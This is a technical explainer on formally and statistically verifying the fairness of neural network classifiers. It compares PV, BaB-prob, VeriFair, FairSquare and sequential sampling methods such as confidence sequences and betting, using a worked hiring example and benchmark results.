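For the small network, CROWN cannot decide the whole square. When the square is cut into quarters, CROWN decides only the box from the previous example, so the hiring rate lies between 0.25 and 1. Boxes of side 0.25 narrow the bounds on the hiring rate to 0.44 and 0.75, and boxes of side 0.125 narrow them to 0.52 and 0.70. At side 0.125, 12 of the 64 boxes are undecided. The boundary between hired and rejected applicants passes through 11 of them, and CROWN's bounds are slightly too loose for the twelfth.

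PV cuts a bounded numerical variable in the middle. If the variable is unbounded, as with a normal distribution, PV first cuts at 0 and then cuts the unbounded part at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the remaining tail has too little probability for PV to select it. For a categorical variable such as race, PV separates one category from all the others.

Which variable to cut matters more than where to cut it. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Boetius and colleagues mostly used BaBSB, which tries a cut along each variable, quickly estimates the resulting bounds with interval arithmetic, and keeps the most promising cut. PV solved all 18 test problems taken from the FairSquare paper with BaBSB, but only eight with the longest-side rule. Replacing CROWN with interval arithmetic reduced the number solved from 18 to 14.

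### Why the verdict is right, and when it arrives

The soundness argument resembles FairSquare's. The boxes never overlap, and PV adds a box's probability to the lower bound only if CROWN has proved that the event happens everywhere in the box. It subtracts a box's probability from the upper bound only if CROWN has proved that the event happens nowhere in the box. Both bounds are valid after every round, so a user who stops PV early still has a correct interval.

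PV is complete under two conditions:

- The selection ratio does not equal the threshold exactly.
- The probability that an event's number is exactly 0 is zero.

Under these conditions, every box with positive probability is eventually processed, and CROWN's bounds tighten as repeated cutting makes the boxes smaller. The undecided probability therefore shrinks towards zero, and the interval for the selection ratio narrows until it no longer contains the threshold.

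The second condition excludes networks whose score is exactly 0 over a whole region. Such a network hires everyone there, but CROWN's lower bound might keep approaching 0 from below without reaching it. Boetius and colleagues call the condition mild because one can instead require a score of at least some tiny $\varepsilon$, but this changes everyone in the flat region from hired to rejected. Taken literally, their own encoding of demographic parity also breaks the condition, because the number for "disadvantaged" is exactly 0 for every disadvantaged person. Changing that number to 0.5 would fix this.

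The completeness proof also requires PV to keep cutting along every variable, which BaBSB does not guarantee. A mixed rule that cuts the longest side every tenth time meets this requirement. It also solved all 18 problems and took only slightly longer.

Unlike FairSquare, PV does not control the rounding errors of ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs are certain only up to these errors. Boetius and colleagues say the method could be extended to cover them.

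The population model must also allow an exact formula for the probability of a box. Independent variables, mixtures and Bayesian networks built from standard distributions all meet this requirement. PV can handle correlated normal variables, which lack such a formula, by drawing independent ones and combining them in an extra layer in front of the network. A similar layer enforces the rule that nobody's years of education exceed their age.

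### Tests against other sound verifiers

The 18 problems combine three small networks from the FairSquare benchmark with its three population models and two fairness conditions: demographic parity, and the same comparison restricted to people aged 18 or over. Boetius and colleagues ran both verifiers on the same desktop computer, with a ten-year-old processor and no graphics card, and allowed 15 minutes per problem. PV solved all 18 and FairSquare solved 14. On those 14, PV's median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44. The longest took PV 17 seconds and FairSquare almost 11 minutes. The four that FairSquare could not finish took PV between 4 and 56 seconds.

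All 18 verdicts were "fair", but three changed to "unfair" when Boetius and colleagues restricted the population models to realistic values, for instance by ruling out negative ages. All three concerned the only network that uses capital gains. A fourth verification problem involving this network had taken 56 seconds and now exceeded the time limit, apparently because the realistic model puts more probability where the network's decision boundary is intricate.

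The comparison with SpaceScanner, a verifier that Hayes Converse and colleagues published in 2020, is less direct because SpaceScanner's code is not public, so its running time comes from their paper. The comparison uses one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise crewless aircraft on avoiding collisions and have five inputs and 300 neurons. The task is to bound the probability of each of five possible recommendations when two of the inputs vary slightly. PV took 21 seconds on average over 125 such problems, and SpaceScanner averaged 33 minutes. Converse and colleagues used a faster computer, but they also used different starting points, which Boetius and colleagues had to replace with random ones.

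A third sound tool, ProVe_SLR, computes exact probabilities for uniformly distributed inputs. For one ACAS Xu network, it took 8 hours and 46 minutes to establish that the network breaks a safety rule on 1.43% of inputs. PV bounded this rate between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The one-hour bounds are enough to prove, for example, that the rate is below 2%. On two harder safety rules, PV's bounds were still wide after an hour, at 0% to 30% and 0% to 15%.

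### MiniACSIncome

The FairSquare networks have only two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons, so Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome. It uses 2018 US census data on about 100,000 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The smallest problem uses only sex as an input, and each later one adds a variable. Every network has ten hidden neurons, and the population model is a Bayesian network fitted to the data. The time limit for PV was one hour per problem.

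| Variables | Variable added | Possible inputs | PV's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sex | 2 | 16 s |
| 2 | Class of work | 16 | 41 s |
| 3 | Education | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | Weekly hours | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | Marital status | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | Race | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | Relationship | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | Age | 2.4 billion | over an hour |

PV solved seven of the eight problems and found all seven networks unfair. It failed to solve the other, which has 2.4 billion possible inputs. Since every variable is discrete, a computer can also run the network on each possible input and add up the probabilities. This was faster than PV with up to three variables and slower with four or more. Between four and seven variables, the number of possible inputs grew about 800-fold, while PV's time grew only sixfold.

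Making the network larger hardly changed PV's running time. Boetius and colleagues tested this on the four-variable problem, using networks with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer or up to ten layers of ten neurons. PV spends most of its time on boxes that the decision boundary passes through, and the number of these boxes depends on the boundary's shape. All the networks on this problem had an accuracy of 74% or 75%, so the larger ones had probably not learned a more complicated boundary. The extra neurons only made each bound take somewhat longer to compute. Boetius and colleagues caution that the result might differ on a task where larger networks perform better.

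An extra variable, by contrast, multiplies the number of boxes along the boundary. In the two-input example, a boundary that runs from one side of the square to the other crosses at least eight boxes of side 0.125. In eight dimensions, a surface that separates the top of the cube from the bottom crosses at least $8^7$ (about two million) boxes of that size. PV can avoid some of this growth by not cutting variables that barely affect the decision.

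Measuring a network's accuracy cannot replace verifying its fairness. The ten wide networks had nearly identical accuracies, but PV found two of them fair and eight unfair.

### Splitting on neurons

Splitting the input space into boxes is impractical for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Verifiers for ordinary robustness avoid this problem by splitting on neurons instead, and *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this idea to probabilities. It picks a ReLU neuron and treats the inputs that activate it separately from those that do not. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer loosens the bounds.

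In the two-input example, one such split is enough. The score is exactly $2t - 0.7$ where $x \ge t$ and $x + t - 0.7$ where $x < t$. The hiring rate is the total area of two polygons, $0.211 + 0.378 = 0.589$, which PV's boxes only approach.

The drawback of splitting on neurons is that the regions have slanted sides, and their probabilities usually have no simple formula. Boetius and colleagues had named neuron splitting as a promising direction but warned of this difficulty. Wang and Tsiotras proved that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks, assuming it can compute the probabilities. It is complete even when the true probability equals the threshold, because a network has finitely many neurons and the bounds are exact once BaB-prob has split on all of them. In their experiments, however, they estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples, so their verdicts are only probably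 sound, though the confidence exceeded 99.99% in more than 99.5% of solved cases.

The experiments concerned robustness to random noise. For example, given a correctly classified image, the verifier had to decide whether the right label would still score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one with a probability of at least 0.95. Each problem had a two-minute time limit. BaB-prob has two versions, which choose neurons to split either layer by layer or by a score that estimates how much each split will help. The table gives the share of problems solved on a selection of the benchmarks. PROVEN, an earlier method, computes linear bounds once and never splits.

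| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, by layer | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 784 | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| Colour photographs, convolutional | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

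PV did better on these two benchmarks with four or five inputs, while BaB-prob did far better on those with 30 or more. The comparison may somewhat understate PV's performance, because PV gains speed from processing many boxes at once but processed only four or eight at a time in these tests. But this is unlikely to explain the results on images.

Many classifiers for hiring or lending have between 10 and 20 attributes, a range that falls between these benchmarks. Wang and Tsiotras did not test fairness, so it is unclear which way of splitting would work better there. BaB-prob could check demographic parity by bounding the same four probabilities as PV, but its sampling errors would carry over into the selection ratio.

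### Using samples to place the cuts

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the boxes but changes where to cut them. PV always cuts a box in the middle, so in the two-input example it needs many cuts, at 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, to locate the boundary at $t = 0.35$. A verifier given a few hundred decisions could cut close to 0.35 straight away.

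Their method takes the most probable undecided box, draws random inputs inside it and runs the network on them. If both safe and unsafe outputs occur, it draws more inputs and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the boundary. It then fits a *regression tree*, a model that divides the box into smaller boxes, each with similar outputs. CROWN checks each smaller box, and the method adds up the probabilities of the decided ones as PV does. The samples affect only the position of the cuts, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but cannot cause a wrong bound. CROWN needs the network's weights, so the paper's claim that the network can be a black box applies only to the sampling.

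A *probabilistic hull* is a box aligned with the axes of the input distribution, which must be normal. The hull's probability is therefore easy to compute even when the inputs are correlated, but the requirement of a normal distribution excludes the discrete attributes that are common in data about people.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, a verifier limited to ReLU networks, by the width of the final interval for the probability of a safe output. On nine ACAS Xu networks, their intervals were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. ProbStar's were 0.046 to 0.120 wide and took 145 to 747 seconds. Their method used a graphics card as well as the processor, while ProbStar used only the processor, but their method was faster on every network even without parallel computing. On four rocket-landing problems with nine inputs, its intervals were again narrower,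 but one was still 0.65 wide, which gives almost no information about the probability.

They also ran a basic branch-and-bound method, for which they cite the PV paper. It timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. On nine similar networks with a smooth activation function, its intervals were still up to 0.23 wide after half an hour, while the new method produced intervals at most 0.08 wide in less time. The basic method always cuts the longest side. With that rule, PV solved only eight of the 18 FairSquare problems, so these results are weak evidence of how PV would perform with its better rule.

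The intervals stayed fairly wide because Li and colleagues stopped splitting once no single undecided box had a probability above a small limit, even if many undecided boxes remained. That could be too early to verify demographic parity. In the hiring example, the selection rates are 0.845 for women and 0.978 for men. If a verifier could only bound the women's rate between 0.81 and 0.88 and the men's between 0.93 and 1, the selection ratio could be anything from 0.81 to 0.95. That range is enough to show that the ratio is above 0.8, but not whether it is above 0.85 or 0.9. More splitting would narrow the range, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the number of boxes still explodes as inputs are added.

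## Sampling until the verdict is safe enough

Branch-and-bound verifiers slow down as a program gets more inputs, because the number of boxes grows. Random sampling avoids this problem. A tester can draw 1,000 women from the population model, run the program on each and record the share it accepts. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of women drawn, not on how many attributes each one has or how the program works. However, an unlucky sample can produce a wrong verdict.

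### A sample size fixed in advance

A *concentration inequality* limits how far an average of random samples is likely to be from the true mean. Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known one in 1963. If $s$ is a group's selection rate and $\hat s$ is the share accepted among $n$ randomly drawn members, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat s - s| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

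The inequality is valid for every $s$ and every $n$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.043.

Suppose the hiring program accepts 845 of 1,000 women and 978 of 1,000 men. The women's selection rate is then between 0.802 and 0.888, and the men's is between 0.935 and 1. Each interval has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so there is at least a 90% chance that both are right. If both are right, the selection ratio is at least 0.802, just above a threshold of 0.8.

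### Why the tester cannot stop at will

The tester in this example was lucky to pick 1,000 samples. A smaller margin would have required more, and nobody knows the margin beforehand. An obvious solution is to recompute the intervals after every sample and stop once they determine the verdict.

This breaks Hoeffding's guarantee, because the 5% limit applies to one check at a preset sample size. A tester who checks after every sample has many chances to see an estimate that is far off, and may stop just when the error is large enough to give a wrong answer.

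Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, simulated 1,000 random walks whose steps average zero. At any step chosen in advance, a walk has at most a 5% chance of exceeding Hoeffding's limit, but about 25% of the walks exceeded it at some point in the first 100,000 steps. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest errors of an average shrink like $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/n}$, slightly slower than $1/\sqrt n$. The average will therefore eventually cross any limit of the form "constant divided by $\sqrt n$", including Hoeffding's, with probability 1.

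The mistake is common in *statistical model checking*, the branch of verification that estimates a system's probabilities from random runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the default methods of ten tools and found that only two used a provably sound method when the user specifies a precision and the tool decides how many runs to make. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) found that six of seven earlier methods in its area reused the same error allowance at every check, which invalidates their published correctness proofs.

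### An inequality that allows stopping

The simplest repair uses the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. If a tester takes at most $T$ samples, it makes at most $T$ checks, so allowing each check an error probability of $\delta/T$ keeps the total at most $\delta$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves this version of Hoeffding's inequality in a few lines. This approach requires a cap on the number of samples, and it doesn't account for the similarity between neighbouring checks, such as those after 5,000 and 5,001 samples, whose averages are almost the same.

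For VeriFair, Bastani and colleagues use an *adaptive* inequality from the paper by Zhao and colleagues, with no cap:

$$\varepsilon(\delta, n) = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac35 \ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac59 \ln(24/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon(\delta, n)$ of the true rate for all $n$ simultaneously. The tester can therefore use any stopping rule, including "stop when the answer looks clear".

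The formula comes from a more efficient use of the union bound, which groups the sample sizes into blocks, each ending at about 1.1 times the size where it began, and gives each block a share of $\delta$. There are about $\log_{1.1} n$ blocks up to size $n$, and the first term in the numerator accounts for them. That term grows slowly, from 2.6 at a thousand samples to 3.0 at a million.

This widens the interval. With 1,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the error rises from 0.043 to 0.078. The interval can't be made much narrower without losing the guarantee. When Zhao and colleagues halved their limit in a test that decides whether an average is positive or negative, the test ran about four times as fast, but its accuracy fell below the required 95%.

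### How VeriFair works

To check demographic parity, VeriFair repeats four steps:

1. Draw one more member of each group, run the program on both and update the two observed selection rates.
2. Compute the error $\varepsilon$ of each rate from the adaptive inequality.
3. Work out the resulting error of the selection ratio.
4. Stop with "fair" if the ratio is above the threshold by at least its error, or "unfair" if it is below by more than its error. Otherwise, return to step 1.

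For the third step, VeriFair has a rule for each arithmetic operation that a fairness condition can contain. Write $X : (E, \varepsilon, \delta)$ if the estimate $E$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $X$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Given this and $X' : (E', \varepsilon', \delta')$, the main rules are:

| Quantity | Estimate | Error | Probability of a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
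| $X + X'$ | $E + E'$ | $\varepsilon + \varepsilon'$ | $\delta + \delta'$ |
| $-X$ | $-E$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ |
| $X \cdot X'$ | $E \cdot E'$ | $\lvert E\rvert\varepsilon' + \lvert E'\rvert\varepsilon + \varepsilon\varepsilon'$ | $\delta + \delta'$ |
| $1/X$, if $\lvert E\rvert > \varepsilon$ | $1/E$ | $\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\lvert E\rvert(\lvert E\rvert - \varepsilon)}$ | $\delta$ |

The rule for sums has a short proof. The first estimate misses by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, and the second misses by more than $\varepsilon'$ with probability at most $\delta'$. By the union bound, the probability that either happens is at most $\delta + \delta'$. If neither happens, the triangle inequality gives

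$$|(E + E') - (X + X')| \;\le\; |E - X| + |E' - X'| \;\le\; \varepsilon + \varepsilon'.$$

The other proofs follow the same pattern. When comparisons are joined by "and" or "or", their error probabilities also add up.

VeriFair divides the permitted error probability $\Delta$ equally among every appearance of a selection rate in the condition. Demographic parity for two groups has two, so each gets $\Delta/2$. Comparing four minority groups with the majority involves eight, so each gets $\Delta/8$. The smaller share increases the number of samples per group by only about 4% in the hiring example, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm.

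The same rules cover other fairness conditions, such as *path-specific causal fairness*. This condition requires that a woman's probability of an offer not be much lower than a man's after the population model redraws a permitted attribute, such as her education, as if she were a man. This requirement compares two averages, so VeriFair can check it if the population model can generate such people.

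### What the guarantee means

VeriFair is probably sound because it can give a wrong verdict only if at least one observed rate is outside its interval when it stops. The adaptive inequality limits the probability of this to $\delta$ for each rate, and the $\delta$s add up to $\Delta$, so the probability of a wrong verdict is at most $\Delta$.

VeriFair may fail to stop if the selection ratio is exactly at the threshold, or if the advantaged group's selection rate is zero, which leaves the ratio undefined.

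Bastani and colleagues also describe $\Delta$ as the probability that a program verified as fair is actually unfair, which is a different quantity. Suppose someone tests 1,000 unfair programs with $\Delta = 0.05$. VeriFair may wrongly pass up to about 50 of them, and every program it passes will be unfair. The distinction hardly matters at their usual setting of $10^{-10}$. They give the chance of winning a Powerball jackpot as roughly $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and call it three times higher than this setting, but it is 30 times higher.

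### Sample sizes for the hiring example

In the hiring example, the true selection rates are 0.845 for women and 0.978 for men. If both groups have the same number of samples, the rules for products and inverses give the ratio an error of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\varepsilon\,(\hat s_{\text{men}} + \hat s_{\text{women}})}{\hat s_{\text{men}}\,(\hat s_{\text{men}} - \varepsilon)}.$$

VeriFair stops when this falls to the margin $m$. Setting the two equal gives the precision required of each rate, and the adaptive inequality then gives the number of samples. With $\Delta = 10^{-10}$, and assuming that the observed rates equal the true ones, the results are:

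| Threshold | Verdict | Margin | Required $\varepsilon$ | Samples per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | fair | 0.064 | 0.0325 | 16,700 |
| 0.85 | fair | 0.014 | 0.0074 | 329,000 |
| 0.9 | unfair | 0.036 | 0.0184 | 52,000 |

When the margin is small, the required $\varepsilon$ is nearly proportional to it. If $C$ is the numerator under the square root in the adaptive inequality, then $n = C/\varepsilon^2$, so

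$$n \;\approx\; \frac{C}{m^2}\left(\frac{s_{\text{men}} + s_{\text{women}}}{s_{\text{men}}^2}\right)^{2}.$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. The margin is about 4.5 times smaller at a threshold of 0.85 than at 0.8, so the test takes about 20 times as many samples.

Extra confidence requires far fewer samples than extra precision. Making $\Delta$ ten times smaller adds $\tfrac59 \ln 10 \approx 1.28$ to $C$, which at the 0.8 threshold means about 1,200 more samples per group. A $\Delta$ of $10^{-5}$ takes 10,700 samples per group and $10^{-10}$ takes 16,700. Even $10^{-100}$ would take only about 126,000, compared with 329,000 at a threshold of 0.85 with $\Delta = 10^{-10}$.

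These figures are higher than necessary because VeriFair uses the same error above and below the estimated ratio and doesn't account for the upper limit of 1 on selection rates. At the 0.8 threshold, showing that the women's rate is at least 0.8 would be enough. With the same inequality, that takes about 8,750 samples per group.

### The Quick Draw test

Sampling only requires running the program, so the program can be very large. Bastani and colleagues tested VeriFair on a recurrent neural network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. The network reads the sketch stroke by stroke in a loop, which FairSquare cannot handle. They used two other networks as population models, one trained to draw dogs the way people in the United States do and the other the way people elsewhere do. The classifier and a population model together have more than 16 million parameters.

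The fairness condition was equal opportunity: the classifier had to recognise dogs in the foreign style at least 85% as often as dogs in the American style. With $\Delta = 10^{-5}$, VeriFair took 14,000 samples and 301 seconds. With $\Delta = 10^{-10}$, it took 28,000 samples and 606 seconds on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. (The paper's introduction gives 697 seconds.)

The ratio was only about 0.59, so the classifier failed by a wide margin, which made the test easy. When Bastani and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.60, VeriFair needed 84 hours, even with $\Delta = 10^{-5}$. At 0.59, it timed out after 96 hours without an answer. By the one-over-margin-squared rule, it would probably have needed weeks.

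Bastani and colleagues consider such close cases unlikely in practice. But an employer that adjusts a classifier until it just passes the four-fifths rule would deliberately create one, and the verifier would take longest to reach a verdict in the cases where that verdict matters most.

The verdict also applies only to generated sketches. If the network for foreign dogs produces worse sketches, the classifier will look unfair even if it treats real sketches equally.

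### Fixed-sample tests and Wald's test

Statistical model checkers used sampling long before fairness verifiers did. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes two standard ways to test whether a probability $p$ reaches a threshold. One is the *single sampling plan*, in which two numbers, $n$ and $c$, are fixed in advance and the answer is "yes" if more than $c$ of $n$ runs succeed. No finite plan can reliably tell 0.7999 from 0.8001, so the user chooses an *indifference region* around the threshold, inside which either answer is acceptable.

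Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from 1945, has an indifference region too, but decides after each run whether to continue. To test whether the women's selection rate is at most $p_0$ or at least $p_1$, it keeps a running total that starts at zero:

$$\text{hired: add } \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{rejected: add } \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

It returns "at least $p_1$" when the total reaches $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and "at most $p_0$" when it falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of wrongly returning "at least $p_1$" and $\beta$ is the permitted probability of wrongly returning "at most $p_0$".

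With $p_0 = 0.79$, $p_1 = 0.81$ and error probabilities of $10^{-10}$, each woman hired adds 0.025 to the total and each one rejected subtracts 0.100. At the true rate of 0.845, the total rises by 0.0056 per woman on average, so it reaches the upper limit of 23.03 after about 4,100 women. A single sampling plan with the same error probabilities takes about 65,000, by a normal approximation. Wald's test would be slower if the true rate were about 0.80, in the middle of the indifference region. The total would then barely change on average with each woman, and the test would take about 212,000 women on average.

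Bastani and colleagues give three reasons for not using Wald's test. The test requires a gap between the two hypotheses, but VeriFair has to give the right answer for any ratio that differs from the threshold. It also requires knowing the type of distribution, although this is not a problem for yes-or-no decisions. Finally, it tests a single probability, whereas demographic parity compares two.

The choice of interval also matters when the sample size is fixed. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact distribution of the number of successes. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 samples, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality. The textbook interval based on a normal approximation is unsound because, for some true probabilities, it misses the true value more often than its stated confidence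 level allows.

### Confidence sequences

Later work in statistics has made sequential sampling much cheaper. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one for each sample size, that satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{for all } n,\; s \in C_n] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence, unlike an ordinary confidence interval, holds at all sample sizes simultaneously with the stated probability. The idea dates from the 1960s, and VeriFair's adaptive inequality gives one such sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) derived a sharper one in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. Using it in VeriFair would reduce the number of samples per group from 16,700 to about 14,400.

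*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) treats the test as a bet, which saves more samples. A gambler bets against a hypothesis under rules that would give no advantage if the hypothesis were true. If the gambler gets very rich anyway, the hypothesis is probably false.

To prove the hiring program fair at a threshold of 0.8, the gambler bets against the hypothesis that the ratio is below 0.8. In each round, the tester draws one woman and one man and computes

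$$X = f(\text{woman}) - 0.8\, f(\text{man}).$$

The mean of $X$ is $s_{\text{women}} - 0.8\,s_{\text{men}}$, which is negative if the hypothesis is true. The gambler starts with one dollar and multiplies it by $1 + \lambda X$ in each round, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler loses money on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler *ever* has $1/\Delta$ dollars is at most $\Delta$. The tester can therefore check the gambler's capital after every round and declare the program fair once it reaches $1/\Delta$.

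With $\lambda = 0.35$, the possible rounds in the hiring example are:

| Decision | Probability | Capital multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Both hired | 0.826 | 1.07 |
| Only the woman hired | 0.019 | 1.35 |
| Only the man hired | 0.152 | 0.72 |
| Neither hired | 0.003 | 1 |

The logarithm of the capital grows by 0.0117 per round on average. For $\Delta = 10^{-10}$, the capital has to reach ten billion dollars, so its logarithm has to grow by 23.03, which takes about 1,960 rounds. VeriFair needs 16,700 samples per group for the same verdict. At a threshold of 0.85, betting with $\lambda = 0.09$ takes about 36,000 rounds, while VeriFair needs 329,000 samples per group.

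These values of $\lambda$ are close to the best possible, but a tester could not choose them in advance without knowing the selection rates. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give rules for setting the size of each bet from the results of earlier rounds. Even with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, the tester would prove fairness at the 0.8 threshold in about 4,200 rounds. To be able to prove unfairness as well, the tester can run a second bet in the opposite direction and give each bet half of $\Delta$, which adds about 60 rounds at $\lambda = 0.35$.

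Betting needs fewer samples than VeriFair for two reasons. VeriFair's inequality allows for the most variable case, a selection rate of one half, while betting takes advantage of the smaller variation in the actual decisions. VeriFair also bounds each rate separately and then combines the worst cases, whereas betting tests the comparison directly. The objection that sequential tests handle only one average doesn't apply here, because demographic parity is a condition on a single average, that of $X$.

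In a neighbouring field, Kueffner and colleagues also reduced sampling in experiments on Markov decision processes. Their method needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best, partly because it used confidence sequences and partly because it chose what to sample more effectively.

### Rare groups and rare decisions

The sample sizes above count members of each group. In the hiring model, a tester can fix the gender and draw as many women as needed. With other population models, VeriFair uses *rejection sampling*: it draws random people and discards those outside the group. On the FairSquare benchmark, it kept about one person in five. If a group makes up 1% of the population, finding 16,700 members takes about 1.67 million draws. Equal opportunity counts only qualified members, so if one in ten members is qualified, it takes about 16.7 million draws.

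A computer can quickly generate that many people from a simple model, but real applicants arrive slowly. If an employer gets 10,000 applicants a year and 1% of them belong to the group, it would take 167 years to get 16,700 applicants from the group.

Bastani and colleagues suggest *importance sampling* as a remedy. The tester draws people from a different distribution, in which the group is common, and weights each result to correct for the difference. This requires formulas for both probability densities, so random draws from the population model are no longer enough. Very large weights also make the estimates less precise.

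Rare favourable decisions cause a similar problem. Suppose the program hired only 8.45% of women and 9.78% of men. The selection ratio would still be 0.864, but VeriFair would have to estimate each rate ten times as precisely, which would take about 1.7 million samples per group instead of 16,700. A method that accounts for variance needs fewer samples, because a selection rate of 9% varies much less from sample to sample than a rate of 50%. For a sample size fixed in advance, a normal approximation gives about 140,000 per group.

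### Rules without exceptions

Sampling cannot prove that something never happens. Suppose a program misbehaves on a set of inputs with total probability $q$. The chance that $n$ random samples all miss this set is

$$(1 - q)^n \approx e^{-qn}.$$

After $n$ samples without a violation, the tester can conclude with confidence $1 - \delta$ that $q$ is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. For 16,700 samples and $\delta = 10^{-10}$, this bound is about 0.14%. More samples lower the bound, but it never reaches zero.

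Robustness requires that no nearby input change the decision, so the probability of a change must be exactly zero. An attacker will search for an input that changes the decision, however improbable it is under the population model. Bastani and colleagues therefore exclude robustness from VeriFair's scope.

Dependency fairness has the same difficulty. If a tester draws random applicants and changes only their gender, no number of unchanged decisions proves that the decision never depends on gender. VeriFair can verify a weaker condition, such as that the decision depends on gender for at most 1% of people. Proving that it depends on gender for nobody requires a white-box method such as FairQuant.

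## What each kind of guarantee costs and assumes

FairSquare and PV give verdicts that are certain, given the population model, while VeriFair's verdicts carry a small risk of error, which the user sets. On some small neural networks, PV proved fairness faster than VeriFair established it with high probability, so certainty does not always take more time. Both kinds of verdict depend on the population model, and a mistake in that model is usually far more likely than a sample that misleads VeriFair.

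### VeriFair against FairSquare

Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair and FairSquare on the 39 problems of the FairSquare benchmark, using the same computer and a limit of 900 seconds per problem. VeriFair ran with $\Delta = 10^{-10}$. It was faster on 30 problems and finished all 39 within 200 seconds each. FairSquare timed out on four, and the two tools' verdicts agreed on the other 35.

The totals below count each timeout as 900 seconds.

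| Population model | VeriFair faster | VeriFair, total | FairSquare, total | FairSquare timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | 5 of 13 | 4 min | 8 min | 0 |
| Bayesian network | 12 of 13 | 5 min | over 24 min | 1 |
| Network with constraint | 13 of 13 | 6 min | over 60 min | 3 |

Eight of FairSquare's nine wins came from the model with independent attributes, which translates into short formulas. Short formulas don't help VeriFair because it only samples people and runs the program on them.

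FairSquare had its largest advantage over VeriFair on a decision tree with 14 conditions, where it took 4 seconds and VeriFair took 120. VeriFair used 365,503 samples there, compared with 4,790 for its easiest problem, probably because the tree gives few people the favourable answer. The tree does not use sex, so with independent attributes its selection ratio is exactly 1, which leaves a wide margin of 0.15. By VeriFair's error formula, that margin requires about 365,500 samples per group if the tree gives about 10% of people the favourable answer.

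VeriFair spent much of its time running slow Python code. When Bastani and colleagues rewrote two of the problems in C++, the time for the 14-condition tree fell from 120 seconds to 0.40. The time for the slowest problem, the same tree on the constrained network, fell from 190 seconds to 0.58. Compiling the program would not speed up FairSquare, which translates it into formulas instead of running it. On the other eight problems where FairSquare was faster, VeriFair was less than ten times slower, so a tenfold speed-up would have made VeriFair faster on all 39.

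FairSquare also became faster after 2017. In its own paper, it could not solve the six-attribute linear classifier under any population model, but in the 2019 comparison by Bastani and colleagues, it took between 5 and 88 seconds. They do not explain the change, which may come from a newer version of the tool or its solver.

### Certainty at a lower price

Boetius and colleagues later ran PV on the benchmark's three neural networks, so all three verifiers have attempted the same nine demographic parity problems. VeriFair's times come from a different computer, Bastani and colleagues' server, so small differences in running time mean little.

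| Network | Population model | FairSquare | PV | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 1 hidden neuron | Independent | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| | Bayesian network | 76 s | 4 s | 3 s |
| | With constraint | 51 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| 2 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | Independent | 4 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| | Bayesian network | 33 s | 4 s | 5 s |
| | With constraint | 59 s | 6 s | 4 s |
| 3 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | Independent | 451 s | 2 s | 6 s |
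| | Bayesian network | over 900 s | 4 s | 88 s |
| | With constraint | over 900 s | 5 s | 111 s |

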